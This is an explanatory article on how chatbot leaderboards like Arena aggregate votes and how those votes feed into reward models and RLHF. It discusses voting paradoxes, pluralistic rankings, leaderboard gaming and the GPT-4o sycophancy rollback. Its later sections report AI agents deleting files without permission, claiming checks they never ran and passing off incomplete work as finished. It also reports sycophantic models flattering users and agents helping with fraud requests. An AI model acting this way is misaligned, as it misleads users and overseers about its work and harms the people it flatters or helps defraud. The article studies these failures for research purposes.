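This is because the best-fitting scores make each chatbot's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If all pairs have met equally often, a chatbot with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores matches the order of the actual wins.

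The proof assumes unlimited votes and that every pair of chatbots is compared equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the two orders may differ if some pairs are compared more often than others. Arena's pairing and reweighting roughly satisfy the equal-frequency condition for its current public chatbots, but not for chatbots that were never on the site at the same time.

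An average win rate can produce a surprising leader. Suppose 60% of voters rank three chatbots in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes accordingly:

| Chatbot | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both rivals, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Its scores predict that A wins 42% of its contests with B, when A wins 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to pick the Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other head-to-head). There is still a case for B, because every voter ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last.

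B's lead also depends on C being in the ranking. Without C, A would be ahead by 70 points. B's developer could therefore benefit from entering C, a weaker chatbot that B always beats. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines how far developers could raise a chatbot's rank by choosing which chatbots to enter and compares the ordinary Borda count with a version that weights ranks differently.

Real votes may contain fewer such conflicts. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other chatbot head-to-head in a selection of early Arena votes, but that the votes broke stricter rules of consistency.

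### Strong and weak preferences

A vote records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a subsidy for students from low-income families. If 80% of users find this information slightly annoying, an answer that includes it loses 80% of the votes, even if the information lets the other 20% afford college.

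Suppose the information leaves each well-off student 1 unit worse off and each poorer student 20 units better off. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2 units, so the losing answer does more good overall. If voters sometimes pick the answer they like less, their votes contain a little information about how strong their preferences are, but the win rate barely rises once preferences are strong. A preference of 3 log-odds units wins 95% of votes, and one twice as strong wins 99.8%.

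The Borda order matches the order of average benefit if individual reactions vary around the average in the same way for every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because reactions to it vary far more than reactions to ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more.

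### Identical results from different populations

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show that even a perfect record of every head-to-head result can hide a large dissatisfied group. They constructed two populations that rank six chatbots, a to f, from best to worst:

| Population | Share of voters | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | abcdef |
| First | 40% | fedcba |
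| Second | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both populations, 60% of voters prefer the chatbot whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet, for each of the fifteen pairs. Any method that uses only these totals must give both populations the same ranking, and the Bradley–Terry model ranks the chatbots abcdef.

Suppose people try only the top three chatbots. In the second population, everyone finds their favourite, which is a for half of them, b for 30% and c for 20%. In the first population, 40% of people see only the three chatbots they like least. Putting f in the top three would give that 40% their favourite.

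Telling the two populations apart requires knowing which votes came from the same person. In the first population, someone who prefers f to a also prefers e to b, while in the second, that person may prefer b to e. Collecting several votes from each person could reveal this difference, but collecting one vote each from more people could not.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test of whether a ranking's top places represent its voters. A top-k list is locally stable unless more than 1/k of the voters prefer the same outside chatbot to every chatbot on the list. In the first population, the top three, abc, fails because 40% of voters prefer f to all three, and the limit is a third. The top two, ab, passes because the limit is then a half. A ranking is locally stable if its top-k list passes for every k, which would be the case here if f came second.

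The limit for first place is 100%, so the test doesn't restrict it. The test also doesn't account for how much better the excluded chatbot is, so someone whose second choice is on the list counts as much as someone who dislikes everything on it.

To find a stable list, the proposed algorithm works in rounds:

1. It asks a sample of voters for comparisons and finds a lottery over small sets of chatbots. The lottery is approximately stable, meaning that few voters would prefer any one outside chatbot to everything in a randomly drawn set.
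2. It adds the set from the lottery that leaves the fewest voters unsatisfied. Roughly speaking, a voter is satisfied if their favourite in this set is at least as good as their favourite in a quarter of the sets drawn from the lottery.
3. It puts the satisfied voters aside and repeats the process for the rest, with sets about half as large.

With high probability, at most about 16/k of the voters prefer any given excluded chatbot to the whole list of k chatbots. To produce a ranking, the algorithm builds lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more chatbots and joins them together, which raises this limit to about 64/k. The limit is at least 100% for the top 64 places, so it guarantees nothing there. The case for using the method on a short list therefore depends on its performance in tests.

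Haghtalab and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated voters because it has to choose which comparisons each person sees. They took the 20 highest-ranked chatbots from a public set of about 136,000 Arena votes and calculated a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompts. Each simulated voter got a random variation of one category's ranking, so the individual preferences were invented even though the category rankings came from real votes.

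When simulated voters stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five failed the test. With more variation, only the top five failed, and with the most variation every list passed. The new algorithm passed at every list length and level of variation, as did a simpler version that adds one chatbot at a time and has no proven guarantee.

The failures look mild. The excluded chatbot was probably a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first in two categories that together supplied 30% of the simulated voters. The preview ranked sixth overall, while the later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. The later release was the second choice in one of the two categories, and a version of ChatGPT that ranked second overall was the second choice in the other. Most of these voters therefore lost their favourite but still had a close substitute in the top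 two.

The simulation also treats each category of prompts as a group of people, so some of the simulated disagreement is a difference in the chatbots' skills. Using the method on Arena would also require many more votes per person. In one simulated run, half the 39,080 voters made at least 24 comparisons, and some made 95. Arena's public record from 2023 and 2024 has fewer than four votes per voter identifier.

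### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery assigns each chatbot a probability instead of a rank. A chatbot drawn with these probabilities wins, on average, at least half its votes against any given rival. If one chatbot beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. In the earlier example with three chatbots, the lottery would therefore always choose A.

Maximal lotteries become more useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A wins 80% of votes against B, B wins 80% against C, and C wins 80% against A. No ranking fits all three results, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same score. The maximal lottery assigns each a probability of one third. Adding an exact copy of A would split A's third between the two copies, so a developer couldn't gain by submitting many near-identical versions.

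When Khalaf and colleagues calculated a maximal lottery from pooled Arena votes, it assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lottery can therefore hide a dissatisfied minority as completely as a ranking does. The researchers propose "robust lotteries", which maximise the lowest win rate among groups of voters. When they applied this method to English, Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts, it divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes the method had not used, it raised the lowest group's win rate and modestly reduced the win rates of the groups that had done best.

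The high rates of disagreement between language groups described above rest on very few votes. The pair of chatbots with the highest rate, 46.7%, received 54 votes on English prompts and 32 on prompts in the other three languages. English voters tended to favor one chatbot, and voters in the other languages tended to favor the other. The rate is the chance that one of two randomly drawn votes is from the English group and the other is from the rest, 2 × (54/86) × (32/86). It depends on how the votes are divided among languages and would be the same if each language had favored its preferred chatbot by a single vote, so it doesn't measure how strongly the languages disagree.

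Khalaf and colleagues also report substantial differences between ethnic and political groups in HUMAINE, using the same measure. Their smallest ethnic group has 1,392 votes for 105 possible pairs of chatbots, or about 13 votes per pair, which is so few that chance alone would often reverse a pair's result.

A lottery also omits much of the information people want from rankings. It gives most chatbots a probability of zero, without showing whether they narrowly missed the top group or were far behind. It can't show a developer that a new version has moved from 40th place to 20th. Someone who can buy only one subscription may not want to choose it at random. The probabilities are more useful to a service that can send requests to several chatbots, especially since the calculation can include a limit on cost.

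### A ranking for every prompt

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but lets the scores depend on the prompt. Frick, Chen and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to score 130 chatbots for any given prompt. The chatbots are therefore ranked differently for a prompt that asks for a horror story than for one that asks for a proof.

This helps with topics too rare to have their own ranking. Questions about SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total. The trained model can use what it has learned from similar prompts. Its average ranking over 100 to 250 prompts from a category came close to the ranking they calculated from that category's votes.

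On 41,507 votes kept out of training, the prompt-specific scores predicted people's choices much better than the overall ranking did. This improvement was several times as large as the overall ranking's advantage over guessing. Frick and colleagues also ran the method on Arena as a "router", which sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, the best of four versions scored 1,389 points and the best single chatbot available to it scored 1,364, a gap that corresponds to the router winning 53.6% of votes between them. The router's score in its weakest category was 51 points higher than the chatbot's score in its own weakest category.

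Two people who type the same prompt still get the same ranking. The method can combine the rankings for a person's past prompts to show which chatbot suits their tasks, but it doesn't use their votes to infer that they dislike long answers. It captures differences in taste only if people with different tastes also write different prompts. In the divided company at the start of this section, it would help if the two groups did different work, but not if they wanted different answers to the same questions.

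### When similar chatbots meet

A single score per chatbot can also predict votes poorly for a reason that may be unrelated to voter disagreement. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that contests between related chatbots were more one-sided than their scores predicted. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other chatbots implied only 60.3%.

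To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number k, set to 1 for unrelated chatbots. They estimated k at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other chatbots from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave less certain estimates of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, in the same order.

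This could happen even if all voters had the same taste. Two versions of a chatbot often share strengths and make the same mistakes on a given prompt. These cancel out in a comparison, so small improvements are easier to see. Unrelated chatbots differ in many ways at once, which makes the result less predictable.

Disagreement between voters can produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone prefers A's new version to its old one by 0.5 log-odds units, so the new one wins 62% of their contests. When the old version meets chatbot B, half the voters favor it by 2 units because they love A's style, and the other half favor B by 2 units because they dislike that style. The old version wins 50% of votes against B, and the new one wins 55%. From those results, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that the new version beats the old one only 55% of the time. The voters' disagreement about style affects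 both contests with B but cancels out when A's two versions meet.

Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's data can't separate these explanations. Differences between topics don't seem enough to explain the pattern, since it remained when they gave each chatbot a separate score for each of 20 topics. A platform could test the role of taste by collecting many votes from the same people and repeating the analysis within groups of like-minded voters. If the excess disappeared, disagreement between voters would be the likely cause.

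The effect hardly changes the ranking, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated chatbots. Correcting for it changed chatbots' ratings by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8. The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on these data, about 260 direct votes between the two versions measured that win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents had an error of 2.5 percentage points even with an unlimited number of votes.

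### In defence of a single score

A single score is easy to understand and needs no information about the voter. Even *Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes the approach as "simple and effective in many settings". A single score per chatbot also fits Arena's pooled results well. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) searched 15,001 decisive votes on 32 chatbots for cycles and other patterns that no set of scores could reproduce. These patterns made up 4.2% of the variation between pairs, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant, but after allowing for chance, using one score per chatbot lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit contained in the result of a fair coin toss.

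More complicated formulas don't help much. Bakshi and colleagues tried several with hundreds of extra parameters but no information about the prompt or how the chatbots were related. The formulas reduced the average prediction error by at most about 0.02%, and they made predictions worse for pairs that were not in the data used to fit them. Frick and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement by using the prompt. If all we know is which two chatbots are competing, one score for each is close to the best available summary.

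But a good fit to pooled results doesn't show that voters agree. The Bradley–Terry model fits the 57.6% win rate in the first example perfectly, whether or not the voters are divided.

Arena's rankings by language and subject already deal with some of these differences. A software company can look at the ranking for programming prompts without waiting for a new voting method. These rankings work best for large categories, and they don't show disagreements within a category.

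### Which ranking suits which user?

The best choice depends on whether someone has to pick one chatbot or can use several, and on what they know about the people who will use it:

| User | Most useful result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer choosing one chatbot for a broad mix of people and tasks | Overall score | Hides dissatisfied minorities |
| A company with one common kind of work | Ranking for that category | Needs thousands of votes per category |
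| A service that can send each request to a different chatbot | Prompt-specific ranking | Gives everyone the same ranking for the same prompt |
| An employer offering staff a choice of three to five chatbots | Locally stable list | Needs many votes per person |
| A service that wants acceptable results for every known group | Robust lottery | Needs enough votes from each group, and gives no full order |
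| A developer replacing an old version with a new one | Direct votes between the two | Doesn't show how either compares with rivals |

The employer in the fourth row could start with a small trial in which 50 employees each compare the five leading chatbots on their own work, several times per pair. The employer could then see whether a large group consistently preferred a chatbot that the others disliked.

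## What happens when votes are used to train and select models?

AI developers advertise a chatbot's place in the ranking, and before a release they let voters compare several unreleased versions to help decide which one to publish. They also train chatbots on votes so that future answers resemble the ones people picked. A buyer misled by a ranking can still try the chatbot and switch, but training on votes builds voters' tastes into the answers all users get, including users who have never visited Arena.

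Arena has begun to train models on its votes too. In October 2026, it described a method that combines 5 million votes with rewards based on written criteria. The method moved FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, to second place in Arena's live text-to-image ranking. Visitors to the same site supplied both the training votes and the votes behind the new rank, so the result shows that the training pleased Arena's visitors but provides little evidence about other people's taste in images.

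### Turning votes into a reward

A chatbot writes too many answers during training for people to judge them all, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the votes. It takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compare whole chatbots, and here the same formula, which has no term for the voter, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that one beats the other.

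To fit the reward model, developers compare its predictions with recorded votes. For each vote they calculate a loss, which is high if the model gave the chosen answer a low probability:

loss = −ln P(the chosen answer wins)

Suppose the two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, so the predicted chance that the first one wins is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the voter picks the first answer and 1.31 if the voter picks the second. A training program then adjusts the reward model to raise the chosen answer's score and lower the other's. The adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the voter's choice. This factor is 0.27 if the voter picks the first answer and 0.73 if the voter picks the second, so a more surprising vote changes the model more.

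The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot can move from its earlier behaviour. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the original chance of each answer by exp(r/c), where r is the answer's score and c is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the chances so that they add up to 100%. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

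### Disagreements that no longer cancel out

In Jha's study, experts and crowdworkers ranked six chatbots identically because most of their disagreements about single answers cancelled out. A reward model learns from the label on each pair of answers, so labels from two groups can teach it opposite preferences even when both groups produce the same ranking.

Suppose chatbots A and B answer 1,000 requests for personal advice. On half of them A is reassuring and B is critical, and on the other half the roles are reversed. In one group of voters, 60% of votes go to the reassuring answer, whichever chatbot wrote it. A then wins 60% of the first half and 40% of the second, or 50% overall. In another group, only 40% of votes go to the reassuring answer, but A again wins 50% overall, so the chatbots tie in both groups.

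A reward model fitted to the first group's votes scores reassuring answers 0.41 higher than critical ones, and one fitted to the second group's votes scores them 0.41 lower. If c is 0.1, a chatbot that reassured people half the time before training will do so 98% of the time after training on the first group's votes, and 2% of the time after training on the second group's. In each case, a 60% majority determines almost every answer, so people in the first group who wanted criticism hardly ever get it.

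With enough data, careless votes cast at random only shrink the gap between the two scores, as they do in a ranking. Differences in votes that correlate with something in the text do more harm, because a reward model can learn them.

### When a reward model exaggerates

A reward model can also give higher scores to features that most people don't prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate that feature. They then had the exaggerated version rewritten back into a normal one, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

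Four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, they gave the higher score to the version with lists 89.5% of the time and to the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their scores conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The conflict rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% for lists, because most people liked them too.

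Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between having more of a feature than the rival answer and being preferred. It averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The reward model's choices clearly favoured the exaggerated features, which people slightly disliked.

This may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. The figure was 54.4% when only one answer used jargon. Good answers may simply contain more lists and technical terms, but a reward model that learns this association will also raise the score of an answer that has only had jargon added. Part of the gap may also exist because the people who judged the rewritten pairs were probably not the ones who produced the training labels, and their tastes may have differed.

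As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labelled the loser. This reduced the models' conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. But someone has to decide which features are faults, and penalising every list would go against what most people in the study preferred.

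### How much can the average user lose?

A reward model that predicts votes perfectly can still lead to a chatbot that serves its users badly, because votes show which answer a user prefers much better than they show how strongly the user prefers it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large this loss can be. They assume that each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1, and that each user votes according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. The formula multiplies the difference in benefit between two answers by a number called the steepness, which works like a voter's discrimination.

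Suppose answer A gives 80% of users a benefit of 0.1 and the other 20% nothing, while answer B gives that 20% a benefit of 1 and the majority nothing. With a steepness of 10, the majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority almost always picks B. A wins 58% of the votes, so a chatbot trained to maximise the reward, with no penalty, always writes A. Users then get an average benefit of 0.08, compared with 0.20 if the chatbot always wrote B.

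Gölz and colleagues call the worst possible value of this ratio the distortion of a training method. For RLHF without a penalty, the distortion is at least roughly the steepness when the steepness is large. With the usual penalty, it can grow exponentially with the steepness or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare. The lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about half the steepness. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this by training a chatbot to win at least half its comparisons against any rival. Maximal lotteries use the same principle. In the example above, Nash learning would still choose A, which wins most of the votes.

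These are worst cases, and nobody has measured the loss for a real chatbot. The calculation also assumes that different people's benefits can be compared on a common scale, which votes alone can't establish. But it does show that collecting more votes of the same kind will not remove the problem.

### Choosing among private versions

A developer can benefit from votes without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the highest-scoring one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happened on Arena. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 chatbots from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

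Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private versions on the main site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the ranking for images. Google had 10 private versions on the main site between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

The highest of several scores is likely to be inflated by luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

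Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so nothing suggested that they differed in quality. That is correct and compatible with the criticism. The 17-point gap was only a little more than one standard error, as expected from identical copies, but a developer who could publish the higher score would still benefit from that chance difference. With margins this wide, picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

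The two sides disagreed much more about the gain from testing more versions. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. More versions should bring a larger gain, so the two figures can't rest on the same assumptions. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena objected that the spread in the original plot was arbitrary and unrelated to Arena's data.

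Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A simple calculation supports this estimate. If 50 identical versions each receive 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest of the 50 scores will then be about 11 points too high on average. As Arena points out, new votes after the release gradually remove this error.

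Private versions usually aren't identical, though. If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points among Arena's voters, the best version will be about 30 points above the average one, and new votes from the same kind of voter won't remove that lead, however many are collected. Arena regards this as a benefit because the site has helped the developer find its best model, though it is the best for Arena's voters and prompts. If the versions' scores among a company's staff have the same spread but a correlation of 0.5 with their Arena scores, choosing Arena's top version gives the staff an expected gain of 15 points over the average version.

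*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that a few companies tested many versions of their models, and Arena's reply shows that the advantage they gained from luck alone was modest. Neither measured how much of the remaining gain would carry over to people other than Arena's voters.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. Even under the same rules, large companies can test far more versions because they have more to submit. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit testing, for example to three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's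 score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but developers can still select the version that best suits voters' tastes.

### Who receives the prompts, and what they are worth

Every comparison also gives a developer a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published weights shared 29.7%. Some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the small company Reka reached at most 3.3%. Private versions also brought in data, and Cohere's share of the prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

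Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons, and that a figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out Llama, Gemma and others with published weights. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with published weights, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to improve the experience for visitors.

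To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and judged which were better.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
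|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, in which the model improves on Arena's prompts rather than in general. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment couldn't show the same gain on Arena itself.

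That objection is sound, but the basic finding is still plausible because some Arena prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they had collected from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The MMLU result is weaker evidence. A model can become much better at writing letters and explaining code without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test, so the lack of a gain on MMLU doesn't rule out a real improvement. Human votes on open-ended prompts from outside Arena would be a fairer test.

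### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd*, reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it second in the ranking. Meta released a different version of Maverick for download.

A few days later, LMArena wrote on X that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version had been customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta's reading of LMArena's rules did not match what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version, named style and tone as important factors, and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

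The case shows that a developer can tune a model to Arena's voters and that a rank may belong to a model nobody can obtain. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, since many may really have liked the longer, livelier answers, though the version ranked lower when LMArena adjusted for style and sentiment. The gap between 2nd and 32nd place may reflect more than tone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. The 27 private tests don't prove that Meta chose this version for its score.

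### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

In one ChatGPT update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Because the update combined the new reward with newer data and changes to the use of memory, OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

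The decision to release the model also depended on user preferences. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It later wrote that this had been the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so it depends on how harsh the user is and on rising standards, as "both are bad" votes do. Unlike an Arena voter, the user knows which product wrote the answer and has no second answer to compare it with. Flattery might be easier to notice next to an anonymous second answer that politely disagrees. The case is therefore good evidence that momentary approval can steer training in a bad direction, but only indirect evidence about pairwise votes.

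### What people choose and what serves them

Suppose someone quarrels with their manager and asks two chatbots whether to resign. One praises their courage, and the other asks how they will pay the rent. They vote for the first, and the vote records only their preference in that moment. The next morning, after calming down, they may wish they had taken the second answer more seriously, and it may take a year to become clear whether resigning was good for them.

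Evidence on agreeable answers suggests that people can prefer answers that affect them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

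The experiments measured intentions straight after a conversation, so they don't show what people later did. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict. But the sycophantic model got higher ratings despite doing worse on the intentions measured, so training on the ratings alone would have favoured it.

When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed raters a normal answer and a sycophantic one, the raters chose the sycophantic one only about half the time. AI evaluators chose it about 75–85% of the time, so replacing human voters with AI judges could make sycophancy worse. The human raters' choices may differ from those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments because the praise wasn't directed at the raters. They were reading replies to invented opinions, such as a complaint about modern art, and had no stake in them. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, which makes them more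 like Cheng's participants, who discussed their own conflicts.

A platform could study how votes differ from considered preferences by asking some voters, a week later, which of the same two answers they were glad to have received. If most of those who changed their minds switched from the agreeable answer to the critical one, that would show how far votes depart from considered preferences. It would not show which answer served people better, since someone can remain pleased with bad advice.

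### Measuring conduct instead of preference

Some of Arena's newer rankings cover qualities that voters can't easily judge. In July 2026, Arena launched one that combines human preference with factual accuracy. In October, it introduced the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, for example by editing files or running programs. Among other failures, Arena found that agents deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones.

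User satisfaction is a poor guide to such failures. Someone who believes a false claim that a program passed its tests will probably be pleased. Arena describes a similar pattern, which it calls "bluffing", in which an agent presents incomplete work as finished. Yet Arena's general agent ranking relies partly on satisfaction. When it opened in June 2026, it used approval buttons, praise and complaints, and users' reactions to corrections. It also used two technical signals, recovery from errors and calls to tools that don't exist. In November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) still included praise and complaints, while alignment had a separate ranking.

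How harshly users judge also affects these signals, but Arena assigns models to sessions at random, which spreads harsh and lenient users evenly across models. Random assignment can't correct for mistakes that no user notices.

An index of misconduct depends on other people's judgement. Someone must define what counts as a failure and how serious each one is, and a person or an AI must then apply that definition to each session. Graders can tell from a log that an agent never ran a test, but they have to interpret whether a user had implicitly permitted it to delete a file. With 90,000 sessions, AI graders probably do much of this work, and they have their own rater effects, such as the differences in severity that Sunkavalli measured among AI essay markers. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. For example, if people picked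 a model's answer 40% of the time, the model would pick its own answer 68% of the time.

The person making a request is sometimes the wrong judge of the response. On 3 December 2026, Arena published a safety ranking of 15 agents with open weights, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena selected 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations, including attempts at fraud and hacking, and gave each agent every request five times in a sandbox without internet access. Other AI models graded the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. A person planning a fraud would presumably vote for the agent that helped, and the people the fraud would harm would have no vote. A reward model trained on that person's vote would score the help more highly.
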